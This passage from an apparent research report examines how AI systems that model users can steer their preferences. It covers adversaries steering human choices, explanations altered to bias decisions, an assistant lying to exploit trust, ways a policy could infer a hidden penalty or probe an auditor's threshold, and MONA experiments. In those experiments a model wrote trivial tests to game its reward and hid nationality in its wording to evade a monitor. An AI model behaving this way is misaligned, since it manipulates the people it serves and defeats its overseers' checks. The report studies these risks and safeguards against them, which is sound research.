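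The learned model seems to be poor at judging what users would otherwise have become once a recommender has pushed them far from the behaviour in its logs. The figures fit this explanation better than the idea that the recommender had learned to exploit errors in its simulator. The model overestimated engagement, which the recommender was trained to maximize, by only 0.09, and most of the error was in the natural-shift score. It also overestimated that score by almost as much for the exploiter trained on the true rules, which had never trained in the learned model. In separate tests, the network that judges what users would otherwise have become did somewhat worse than the others. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because it relies on a rough estimate of initial preferences and has to predict the effects of a recommender that did not produce its training data.

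Training in the learned model did distort a different comparison. When evaluated in that model, each recommender trained there scored higher on its own objective than its counterpart trained on the true rules. Estimated engagement was 6.49 for the exploiter trained in the learned model and 5.58 for the one trained on the true rules. The estimated sums for the penalized recommenders were 15.15 and 14.87, respectively. The true order was reversed in both pairs, so a designer who used the learned model to choose within either pair would have chosen the worse recommender.

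These errors may be worse for designers than for exploiters. A firm can check its engagement forecast against clicks and viewing time after deployment. But nobody observes what the same person would have come to like with random recommendations, so an error in the natural-shift score could go unnoticed.

### What the simulation takes for granted

Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment that rewards manipulation, and they say that not every real platform will be like this. Their simulated users also had to choose something from every list and couldn't leave, so the exploiter could not drive them away.

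The assumed choice model is another weakness. Predictions stayed accurate when it was slightly wrong but got worse when it was very wrong. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong choice model also predicted held-out choices less well, so a designer could use those predictions to detect the problem. But different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices, so accurate predictions of choices don't prove that the model has inferred the preferences correctly.

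The baselines are even more contestable. If most of a platform's catalogue is celebrity gossip, random recommendations will mostly be gossip, and the "natural" shift will reflect what publishers chose to produce. People can also get locked into their initial preferences, as Bob did. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that periodically asking people again what they want might not help, because the system could have entrenched their views by then. They also object that judging a system by natural shifts means giving up on helping people improve more than they would have alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or therapist.

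The 2022 method doesn't determine which baseline is right. Carroll and colleagues describe their weighted sum as a way to hedge between several imperfect ideas of what is good for a user, and their distances as a way to flag policies for closer investigation.

### Budgets for influence

With a penalty, a recommender can still cause a large shift if it earns enough engagement by doing so. A budget forbids shifts above a fixed size, whatever they earn. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose two limits on how far a policy $\pi$ may move a person's preferences $\theta_t$ from where a baseline policy $\pi_0$ would have taken them:

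$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step.}$$

The budget $B$ limits total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ limits influence at each step. The baseline can depend on the setting, so designers might compare an educational system with a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance $d$ and both limits for others to choose.

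The limit on each step is meant to control how quickly people change, but as written it limits how far a person can be from the baseline at any moment. A system could therefore move someone the full permitted distance in one step. A cap on the change in $\Delta_t$ between steps would come closer to the aim. The total budget counts a lasting shift again at every step, so a permanent shift of 0.1 would exhaust a budget of 1 after ten steps, even if it came from good teaching.

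Averages can also hide influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender strengthened left-wing users' attachment to the left and right-wing users' attachment to the right. These changes could cancel out when averaged over all users and use up none of the budget. A separate budget for each user would solve this, but it would require a user model that is accurate about individuals.

Any such budget relies on an estimate of self-influence, so errors in the estimate affect whether a system appears to be within budget. In the simulated recommender, the distance $D$ from natural preferences is engagement minus the natural-shift score. The exploiter trained in the learned model had an estimated distance of 5.01 and a true distance of 8.23. If the designers had set a budget of 6 for $D$, the exploiter would have appeared to be within budget when it was actually over.

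### How simulated users differ from real ones

In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to imitate simulated users. Imitating real people may be much harder. Several studies from 2026 tested how closely simulated users resemble real ones. Most used language models told to play a user, instead of a network fitted to logged choices, so they are only indirect evidence about Carroll and colleagues' method.

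Simulated users tend to be too easy to please. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to volunteer information early and rarely complained about the agent's mistakes. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that simulated users accept most film recommendations, while real users reject nearly half. A designer using a user model this agreeable could underestimate how strongly people would resist being steered.

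A simulator can also fail to keep a user's traits separate. Simulated users for recommenders often have a setting for how active they are, which should affect only how long they browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) shows that this setting also affects what the simulated users seem to like, which distorts evaluations based on satisfaction. A user model with the same fault might show a change in preferences when someone had only become more active.

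*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared the range of behaviour in real conversations with that of 24 simulators. Its main measure is zero when two groups behave identically. On coding tasks, two groups of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. On writing tasks, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411. Simulators left out some common behaviours and produced others that real users did not, and larger models were not consistently better. The omissions matter for manipulation because Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target just 2% of its users, and testing a policy on a user model that left out such a group would not reveal that the policy could harm them.

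*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of the consequences of training in a poor simulator. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and tested some of the trained copies with 283 people. Training with a language model that played the user raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one in only 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. When the simulator was instead a model fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

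This assistant also scored highest with every simulator in the study, including those not used to train it. Suh and colleagues suggest trying assistants on unfamiliar simulators as an inexpensive check before testing them on people. The same check might have helped with the simulated recommenders, where the learned model was biased toward the policies trained in it.

The results are also relevant to premise 2. An exploiter who optimizes against an unrealistic user model may gain nothing when real people use the system. A model fitted to real behaviour makes optimization work better on people, whatever the goal. In this experiment, the goal was good answers, as judged by other language models, so the results don't show how much such a model would help someone who wanted to change people's preferences.

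Even a model that predicts people's immediate reactions well can mislead over a longer period. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives the example of two models that draft emails, where a draft counts as a success if the user copies it. One writes usable but generic drafts. The other is at least as good at every kind of email and often writes excellent drafts, so its users start to trust it with harder emails. Over two rounds, the better model succeeds about 81% of the time and the worse one about 87%. A firm that replayed the same logged requests to both models would choose the better one, but in a live trial it might choose the worse one because that model kept its users on easy tasks. Li adds that small differences between simulated and real users can grow over a conversation, as each side responds to the other. Carroll and colleagues' forecasts could have the same problem, because the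 model predicts each choice from a history that includes its earlier simulated choices.

Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator also has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant's behaviour. One remedy they discuss is to retrain the simulator repeatedly. A firm that did this for a recommender that changes its users would need data from people who had already used the recommender.

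## Experiments on people and measurements on live platforms

Carroll and colleagues showed that one user model can train both a recommender that exploits its users and one that avoids doing so, but they tested both on simulated users. Several research groups have tried a harder test, in which they fit a model to some people's behaviour, train a system to steer that model, and then see whether the system can steer other people. These experiments show whether a model of human responses is good enough to use on humans, which premise 2 depends on. Most of them don't show a learner changing its own training data, because the system had finished learning before it was tried on the participants.

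### Steering people the model had never seen

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) starts with a simple game. On each trial, a player picks one of two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, an adversary decides whether each square will pay. It tries to make the player pick one square, the target, as often as possible. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it can't reward only the target.

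The researchers first trained a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past choices and rewards from one trial to the next, to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against it. When 157 new people played against the adversary, the network followed each player's choices and passed its summary to the adversary. The players picked the target on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% in simulated games against the network. The natural baseline is 50%, which is the rate equal rewards would suggest, not one measured in a control group.

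In simulation, the adversary's main tactic was to place the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose that square. To set this up, it rewarded choices of the target early on, until the player had settled on it. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back to the target. For them, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

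An explicit estimate was very valuable here. Dezfouli and colleagues considered training the adversary directly on people but judged that this would take too many games to be feasible. Just to choose the best version of the adversary for this task, they used 324,000 simulated games, far more than a manipulator could play with real people. They compared 18 combinations of settings at nine points in training, with 2,000 games for each comparison.

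The estimate also had to describe the right kind of learner. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, the simple algorithm that Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their recommender. It got Q-learners to pick the target 73.4% of the time, but the network fitted to people only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human behaviour did even worse against Q-learners, at 55.2%. A manipulator using a generic theory of how learners respond to reward therefore gained less than a third of the available advantage over 50%.

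In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose only the order of the shapes, and it relied on a model of how people behave on average, with no information about how the current player was doing. Even so, 139 people made an average of 11.7 errors with its ordering, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to respond to them by mistake.

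### One model of trust, two goals

The third task was an exchange game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to the choices of 232 people who had played against a trustee that repaid at random. They then trained two adversaries against the network, one to maximize its own earnings and the other to minimize the gap between its total earnings and the investor's.

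Both adversaries worked on new people. The selfish adversary played 209 investors and earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. The fair adversary played 155 investors and left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the random trustee or the selfish adversary (p < 0.001 for both results).

Both adversaries also began with generous repayments to encourage larger investments. The fair one needed larger investments to equalize earnings. An investor who sends $x$ units keeps $20 - x$, and the trustee receives $3x$, so if $x$ is less than 5, the investor finishes the round ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. The selfish adversary then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair one moved towards repaying in proportion to the investment. When an investor sent 10 units, it returned about 30% of the tripled amount, which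 left each player with about 20.

This supports the idea that one estimate can serve good and bad ends. But premise 2 is about limiting influence, and the fair adversary didn't limit its influence. It steered people as deliberately as the selfish one did, but towards an outcome most people would prefer.

### Changing only the target

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) made a cleaner comparison. Participants made yes-or-no judgements with help from an AI system, which recommended an answer and explained it by scoring how much each feature of the case had contributed. For example, the explanation might show that a person's job counted towards a high income and their age against it. For each of four tasks, Li and Yin fitted a neural network to predict a person's final decision from the case, the recommendation and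 the explanation.

They then searched for explanations that would lead people to a chosen decision. The search started from random scores and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the network's predicted probability of that decision. The only other requirement was that the sum of the scores still support the AI system's recommendation. The recommendation didn't change, and the search needed no access to the system that produced it.

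Li and Yin ran the search with two kinds of target, unfair and helpful. The unfair target depended on the case's group. In the income task, for instance, it was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. The helpful target was a best guess at the correct answer. New participants then saw either altered explanations or ordinary ones from two standard methods, with 46 to 92 people in each experimental group.

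| Task | People used to fit the model | Model's accuracy | Result with the unfair target | Result with the helpful target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | 78 | 74% | Less fair (p < 0.05) | More accurate |
| Will this defendant reoffend? | 80 | 79% | Less fair (p < 0.05) | More accurate |
| Is this text biased? | 72 | 65% | Less fair (p < 0.01) | More accurate |
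| Is this text toxic? | 42 | 76% | Weak evidence of less fairness (p < 0.1) | No significant change |

Li and Yin measured fairness by how far people's error rates differed between groups, such as how often they wrongly judged women and men to have a high income. They checked false positives and false negatives separately, and found the effect in false positives for three tasks and in false negatives for the task about biased text. These tests show that the altered explanations had an effect, but not that it was large. The toxicity task left little room for improvement, since people were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary explanations.

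The task with the least accurate behaviour model also gave the strongest statistical evidence of unfairness, and people improved in the same task when the target was helpful. So even quite a rough estimate can be useful for both purposes. For premise 2, this suggests that keeping an estimate imprecise may not be much protection.

To choose helpful targets, however, Li and Yin had to estimate when the AI system was probably wrong, which they did by combining its recommendations with judgements that people had made on their own. They needed only a label for each case, such as the person's sex, to choose unfair targets. The designer of a penalty similarly needs a baseline as well as a model of influence.

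Participants rated the altered explanations about as highly as the ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness and several other qualities, with no significant differences. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation and so had nothing to compare it with. The helpful explanations were as misleading as the unfair ones about how the AI system reached its recommendation, because the search chose the scores for their effect on people.

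### Whether a more accurate model does more harm

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of human trust by building an attacker on each. Teams of three university students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round they answered individually, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right.

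In the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score. The team would stop giving it points if it lied too often, so it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to lie. When it lied, it agreed with whichever team member had been most accurate so far, provided that person was wrong in that round.

One attacker used a psychological model in which trust rises with each correct answer and falls with each mistake. The other used a neural network fitted to data on how people had assigned points. The network predicted the points better than the psychological model, which did worse than assuming an equal split.

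The network-based attacker, which used the more accurate model, did significantly more damage than the attacker based on the psychological model (p < 0.05). The 13 teams that faced the network-based attacker scored significantly lower than they had without an attack (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the other attacker also scored lower, but that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

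It is hard to attribute the whole difference to accuracy because the attackers had different reward functions and there were only 25 teams. The network-based attacker planned only five rounds ahead, while the other planned for the rest of the game, which should have put the network-based attacker at a disadvantage. The result therefore fits the pattern in the simulated recommenders, where better knowledge helped the exploiter, but comparing two attackers that differed only in their models would give stronger evidence.

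Musaffar and colleagues note that people came to distrust the assistant only after it had done significant harm. Several language models that were given the same games and asked to assign the points also scored lower during the attacks. The researchers suggest that designers could use trust models to find out why people trust the wrong teammate, and build assistants that correct for it. The attack worked best where everyone learned the right answer immediately, so it might transfer poorly to decisions whose results take years to appear.

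### Using the model to detect steering

Dezfouli's fair trustee and Li and Yin's helpful explanations put an estimate to good use, but neither used it to restrain a system. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by proposing an audit that examines people's behaviour for signs that someone has been steering them through rewards.

They studied the same kinds of task as Dezfouli and colleagues' first two, but fitted much smaller networks, with only four internal units, which are simple enough to analyse directly. For example, an auditor can work out where a person's preference would settle if they kept choosing one square and never got a reward. On a log-odds scale, where zero means no preference, it would settle at −0.24 normally and +1.11 under an adversary, so the same run of unrewarded choices would leave the person with the opposite preference.

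The audit fits one of these networks to a user's behaviour, finds the settling point, and raises an alarm if that point lies outside the normal range. The alarm would be of limited use to a manipulator because it shows that someone has changed but not how to change them, so it is a possible counterexample to premise 2. However, a manipulator with the audit could still use it to reject any reward schedule that would set off the alarm.

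But the same analysis predicts who is easy to steer. People's settling points before any manipulation correlated with their later susceptibility ($r = -0.60$), and the 36% who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. George and colleagues present this as a way to find people at risk before anyone manipulates them, but it would be equally useful for choosing targets.

A platform would also be much harder to audit than a laboratory game. The auditor needs to measure the normal range of behaviour in people whom nobody has steered, and a service that has ranked everyone's content for years may have no such people. Even an accurate alarm would go off for a good tutor's influence as well as for harmful steering, because both would move a person's behaviour away from its usual pattern.

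### How Google measured what its ads taught people

By 2011, Google was using an estimate of its long-term influence on users. People who see poor ads learn to ignore ads, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls these changes ads blindness and sightedness. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to auto-induced distributional shift, because the ads Google shows today change the clicks it will get in a few months.

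An ordinary experiment can't separate this learning from the immediate effect of the ads. If a group that sees more ads clicks on a smaller share of them, its members may have learned to ignore ads, or the extra ads may be worse. Hohnhold and colleagues tried to separate the two with statistical models and found it practically impossible, because the immediate effects kept changing and were much larger than the learning.

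The researchers showed two groups different ads for several months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier. To track the learning as it happened, they also showed the new ads each day to a fresh sample of users who almost always saw the old ads. They compared this sample with people who had seen the new ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so the comparison isolated the effect of experience.

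After each of ten changes to the ad system, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level at roughly the same rate. The team then built a model to predict the long-term change from measurements available quickly. Their accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes blindness and sightedness mainly to the relevance of the ads people had seen and the quality of the pages the ads led to.

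Google added these predictions to the criteria it used to evaluate changes to its ads. In 2011, it changed how it chose and ordered ads to account for the long-term effect of showing each one, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

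In this report's terms, Google exploited its self-influence estimate by choosing ads partly for the future behaviour they would produce. As a result, people saw fewer and better ads. Short experiments that ignored this effect on behaviour could have supported showing more ads. So exploitation can benefit users when what annoys them also costs the firm money. It would not have helped users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where polarizing them brought in more clicks.

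This is also a rare account of how difficult it is to build a real estimate. Each long-term study supplied one data point and usually took about three months, so the team had very little data. Their model predicted responses to many changes to which ads appeared, but they found changes to the page design much harder to model. They measured only the average response of large groups, which is enough to decide how many ads to show but not to identify the individuals who are easiest to influence.

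### Removing emotional posts from Facebook

Google could not have learned any of this without showing some people worse ads for months. Facebook's best-known experiment raised the same problem more sharply. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, changed the feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. They randomly withheld some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another, and compared each group with its own control group.

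People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The textbook *Bit by Bit* stresses that both changes were slight. The researchers used software to classify the words people wrote, so they did not directly measure how people felt.

According to Privacy International's account of the Facebook study, people also posted less, and so gave the platform less data, when it reduced either happy or sad content. A ranking system rewarded for posts could therefore gain by showing people more emotional content of either kind. The experiment's results would help such a system, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

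Kramer, who worked at Facebook, later gave reasons for the study that point to both uses. The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014) quotes Kramer mentioning the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and a concern that friends' negativity might put people off visiting Facebook. Knowing how posts affect people helps with either concern, but a company that cared only about visits would act on the second.

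Public criticism focused on consent. According to Scientific American, Facebook held that users had given informed consent by accepting its Data Use Policy. Critics asked whether that was enough and whether people should have been able to opt out.

### Measuring a search engine from outside

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) showed in *An engine not a camera* that an outsider can run this kind of experiment with the participants' agreement. They wanted a lower bound on search engines' performative power, which measures how far a firm can move people's data by changing its algorithm. Their example was the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

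The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged search pages before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid some of the ads and shopping boxes. It never added anything, and it recorded which position people clicked but not what they searched for. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, ads and boxes at the top of the page, combined with a drop of one place, reduced the first result's clicks by 66%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used these figures to estimate Google's influence on a hypothetical site's traffic. If 80% of the site's visitors come through Google, and 70% of those arrive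 while the site is among the top two results, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic with small changes to the page.

In every arrangement, whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average, so each ranking was close to performatively stable. If a search engine used raw clicks to check its ranking, they would seem to confirm almost any order it tried. Google's own order still appeared to be better, because the result it ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

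Like Google and Facebook, the researchers had to influence people to measure influence, but their participants had installed the extension knowing what the study was for. To reduce the effect of that knowledge, they discarded each person's first four days of clicks. They also kept the changes small. An earlier experiment on Bing for the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users noticed that the results had worsened. Obtaining informed consent limited the sample to a small group whom the researchers had contacted personally, so the exact figures may not hold for the public.

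This took little modelling, which is the important point for premise 2. The researchers compared clicks under a few arrangements and needed no theory of why people prefer the first result. Their estimate is enough to show a regulator that the firm has power over traffic. The firm can also use it to see which arrangement diverts the most clicks from a rival, although a search engine could easily discover that with its own experiments.

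### How far covert influence moves opinions

A search engine can almost halve a link's clicks by moving it down one place, but people's opinions may be much harder to change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people over two months in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

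Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument they didn't ask for.

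Even the effects of open persuasion may fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems had moved participants' views by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside such studies that matches their results.

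These findings are a good reason to doubt that a deployed chatbot could easily change its users' politics, but they are weaker evidence about a system that optimizes against a model of its users. Velez and colleagues tested covert arguments about one topic, which could be made only when that topic came up. Dezfouli's adversary controlled every reward its players received and had been trained on a model of how people respond. Most platforms probably fall in between, since they control what appears on the screen but not whether people care about it.

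An average effect of 1 point could also come from much larger effects on a few people, like the small group that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target, although nothing suggests that this happened in the experiment. Even a small effect spread over everyone can be large enough for an optimizer to find. If opinion on a question is evenly split, a firm needs about 78,000 people, divided equally into two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the usual significance level. Facebook's experiment had more than eight times that many. Whether a learner would pursue such a small effect depends on how much reward it gains, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarized its users even though it gained very little.

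## Whether to keep the estimate outside the trained policy

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary could steer new people because it had first trained on a model of human choices. A cautious designer might therefore want to keep such a model away from a policy that will deal with the public. The designer could stop the policy from consulting the estimate, or could leave its knowledge intact and train it without rewarding influence. Premise 3 requires both an estimate and a reward that depends on the result, so either step should be enough in principle, but in practice it is hard to be sure that either has worked.

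### Why separation looks attractive

A policy that can query a self-influence estimate can plan with it. A recommender could predict what a reader would click next month after any sequence of articles, including sequences nobody has shown, and choose the best one. Without the estimate, it would have to find that sequence by trial and error on real readers, which takes longer and leaves a record in the logs that the recommender's owner might notice. It may also never find the sequence because, as Eshuijs and colleagues argue, training can't reinforce a harmful reply that the model almost never gives.

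Keeping the estimate separate also prevents the policy's training from distorting it. Suppose the video service trains a single network both to choose its forecast $\theta$ and to estimate $b$, the extra hours people watch for each hour of forecast. The true value of $b$ is 0.5 and the penalty is $3(b\theta)^2$, so the correct penalty for a forecast of 2 is 3. Training could reduce the penalty by lowering the forecast, but it could also push the estimate of $b$ to zero, which would remove the penalty without changing the forecast's effect on viewers. If the designer instead fits $b$ to viewing records and then freezes it, training can reduce the penalty only by changing the forecast.

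A separate estimator is also easier to control, because its owner can restrict access to it or delete it. If the policy itself has learned the estimate, every copy of the policy contains it.

### What a blind policy gets wrong

A policy can influence its data without an estimate of that influence. The video service that simply kept retraining had no model of its effect on viewers but still doubled their viewing.

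A policy without an estimate also can't avoid harms that it doesn't foresee. Suppose someone tells a chatbot every evening about arguments with their partner. Two possible replies are equally kind and accurate, but one invites the person to come back tomorrow and the other suggests calling a friend. The chatbot can see that the first might leave them more isolated only if it forecasts how they will change. A penalty during training might have taught it a habit that happens to cover this case, but otherwise it has no way to work out the difference. Hiding users' goals from Zhang and colleagues' chatbot caused a related problem, because the chatbot then also gave undeserved support to people who hadn't wanted any.

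Separation may also make a system less useful. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites improvements of 15–30% from personalization on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. The methods it surveys include giving the model a user's past conversations and continuously updating a numerical summary of each user's preferences. Both put a user model inside the policy. Modeling what someone likes is different from modeling how they would change, but a policy that follows the same person's tastes for months has much of the data it would need to learn the second. To address manipulation, the paper proposes "bounded personalization", which adapts to individuals within safety constraints that are the same for everyone. This limits what the policy may do with its knowledge of users but doesn't remove that knowledge.

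If Bengio and colleagues are right that a predictor can safely forecast its own effects, the reward matters more than the knowledge, so a designer who could reliably withhold only one should withhold the reward.

### Who holds the estimate and what reaches the policy

Four arrangements keep the estimate outside the policy, at least nominally.

| Arrangement | Who holds the estimate | What reaches the policy |
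|---|---|---|
| Offline simulator | The designer | Nothing if the designer only tests finished policies; simulated experience if the policy trains there |
| Frozen estimator | A fixed component of the training system | A penalty |
| Foresighted overseer | A person or model that judges single steps | An approval score, given before the consequences are known |
| Outside auditor | A regulator, researcher or contractor | Nothing directly, although the firm may act on the findings |

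Where the estimate is stored matters less than the table might suggest. The number of times the optimizer can query it and the amount of information each query returns matter more. Carroll and colleagues' recommenders could not inspect the internals of the user model, but they trained on its simulated users, and the one without a penalty learned to exploit them. It would have learned just as much if the simulator had been on a locked server.

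At one extreme, the designer simulates a finished policy once and either accepts or rejects it. The result carries at most one bit of information and is not used in training. But few firms would abandon a product after one rejection, and a designer who adjusts the training and tries again until a policy passes becomes an outer loop around training, like the cloning in Krueger and colleagues' simulations. If a harmful policy has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes in 20 independent attempts is 64%.

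Repeated verdicts can also reveal the estimate. For example, the video service's auditor might reject any forecast that shifts average viewing by more than half an hour, which rules out forecasts above 1. A service that doesn't know the cut-off can submit a forecast of 2.5, then 1.25, and keep halving the range. Nine verdicts locate the cut-off to within 0.01. If the service knows the half-hour rule and that the response is linear, it can then calculate the slope.

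### What a penalty gives away

A frozen estimator that returns a numerical penalty reveals far more per answer. Suppose the service knows that its penalty is three times the squared shift in average viewing. If it tries a forecast of 1 and gets a penalty of 0.75, it can divide by 3 to get 0.25, then take the square root to find a shift of 0.5 hours. The service needs only this one penalty to work out the slope that the designer meant to keep from it.

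This would be harder for a real policy. If the service didn't know the weight of 3, it could infer from readings of 0.75 at a forecast of 1 and 3 at a forecast of 2 that the shift grows in proportion to the forecast, but not how large the shift is. Because the shift is squared, the service also couldn't tell whether viewing went up or down. A large network would need many more readings, although training supplies a great many.

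While a sufficiently large penalty is in force, knowing how it works mostly helps the policy avoid it. The leak becomes a risk if someone later removes the penalty or fine-tunes the policy for engagement, because the policy may already have learned which outputs influence people most. Even then, the leak covers only what the penalty measured. For the video service, that excludes the variance the service profited from changing.

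### Searching for the estimator's mistakes

An estimator can be fairly accurate on a typical policy and badly wrong about the policy that training selects. Suppose 100 candidate policies would each shift viewing by one hour, and the estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 hours. On average, the lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.25 hours, so a designer who picks that policy will underestimate its effect by a factor of about four. For a single policy chosen in advance, an estimate that low would occur less than 1% of the time.

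Training makes this worse because it can search systematically. It also moves policies away from the behaviour that the estimator learned from. In one such case, the learned user model overestimated its exploiter's total score by more than a factor of two.

One defence is to keep a second estimator out of training and use it for a single final check. Suh and colleagues similarly advise trying assistants on unfamiliar simulators. The check helps only if the second estimator makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if the designer fitted both to the same logs.

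### An overseer who approves single steps

An overseer can use foresight in a different way, by judging actions before anyone knows how they turn out. *MONA* develops this idea for reinforcement learning agents that work in several steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which means that the training is short-sighted and the overseer is not. The method works as follows:

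1. The agent observes its situation $s$ and takes an action $a$.
2. The environment returns any immediate reward, $r^I(s,a)$.
3. The overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task and gives it an approval score, $r^A(s,a)$. The score must not depend on what happens afterwards.
4. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the sum of these two numbers for this step alone. No reward from later steps counts towards the action.

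The policy that this training aims for is

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right],$$

whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds the agent's own expected future reward. An agent trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, provided that each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. But it gains nothing from setting up a later reward that the overseer didn't have in mind. This holds even if the agent knows how to do so, which means that MONA withholds the payoff and doesn't rely on the agent's ignorance.

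Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender initially lost about 0.3 clicks by showing a right-wing article to a strongly left-wing user, but recovered them later once the user had become more partisan. Under MONA, those later clicks wouldn't count. The recommender would show the article only if the overseer gave it at least 0.3 more approval than a left-wing one, and an overseer who thought about the likely effect would have little reason to do so.

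### How MONA performed

Google DeepMind researchers tested their MONA method in three artificial settings, each of which allowed a high reward for cheating over several steps. When they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, they gave both methods the same rewards for each step. The methods differed in whether rewards from later steps could reinforce earlier ones.

In the first setting, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid, correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem properly. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is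 a small example of self-influence, because the model's first output shapes the standard for its second.

In the second setting, the model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

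The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to pass an applicant's nationality to its later decision through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced its performance. The change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

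The monitor in this experiment was a frozen model that returned only a penalty. Both agents kept that penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes this a clear example of a policy satisfying a frozen estimator while doing what the estimator was supposed to prevent. It is weaker evidence that the penalty taught the model to hide, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still concealed it in the tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

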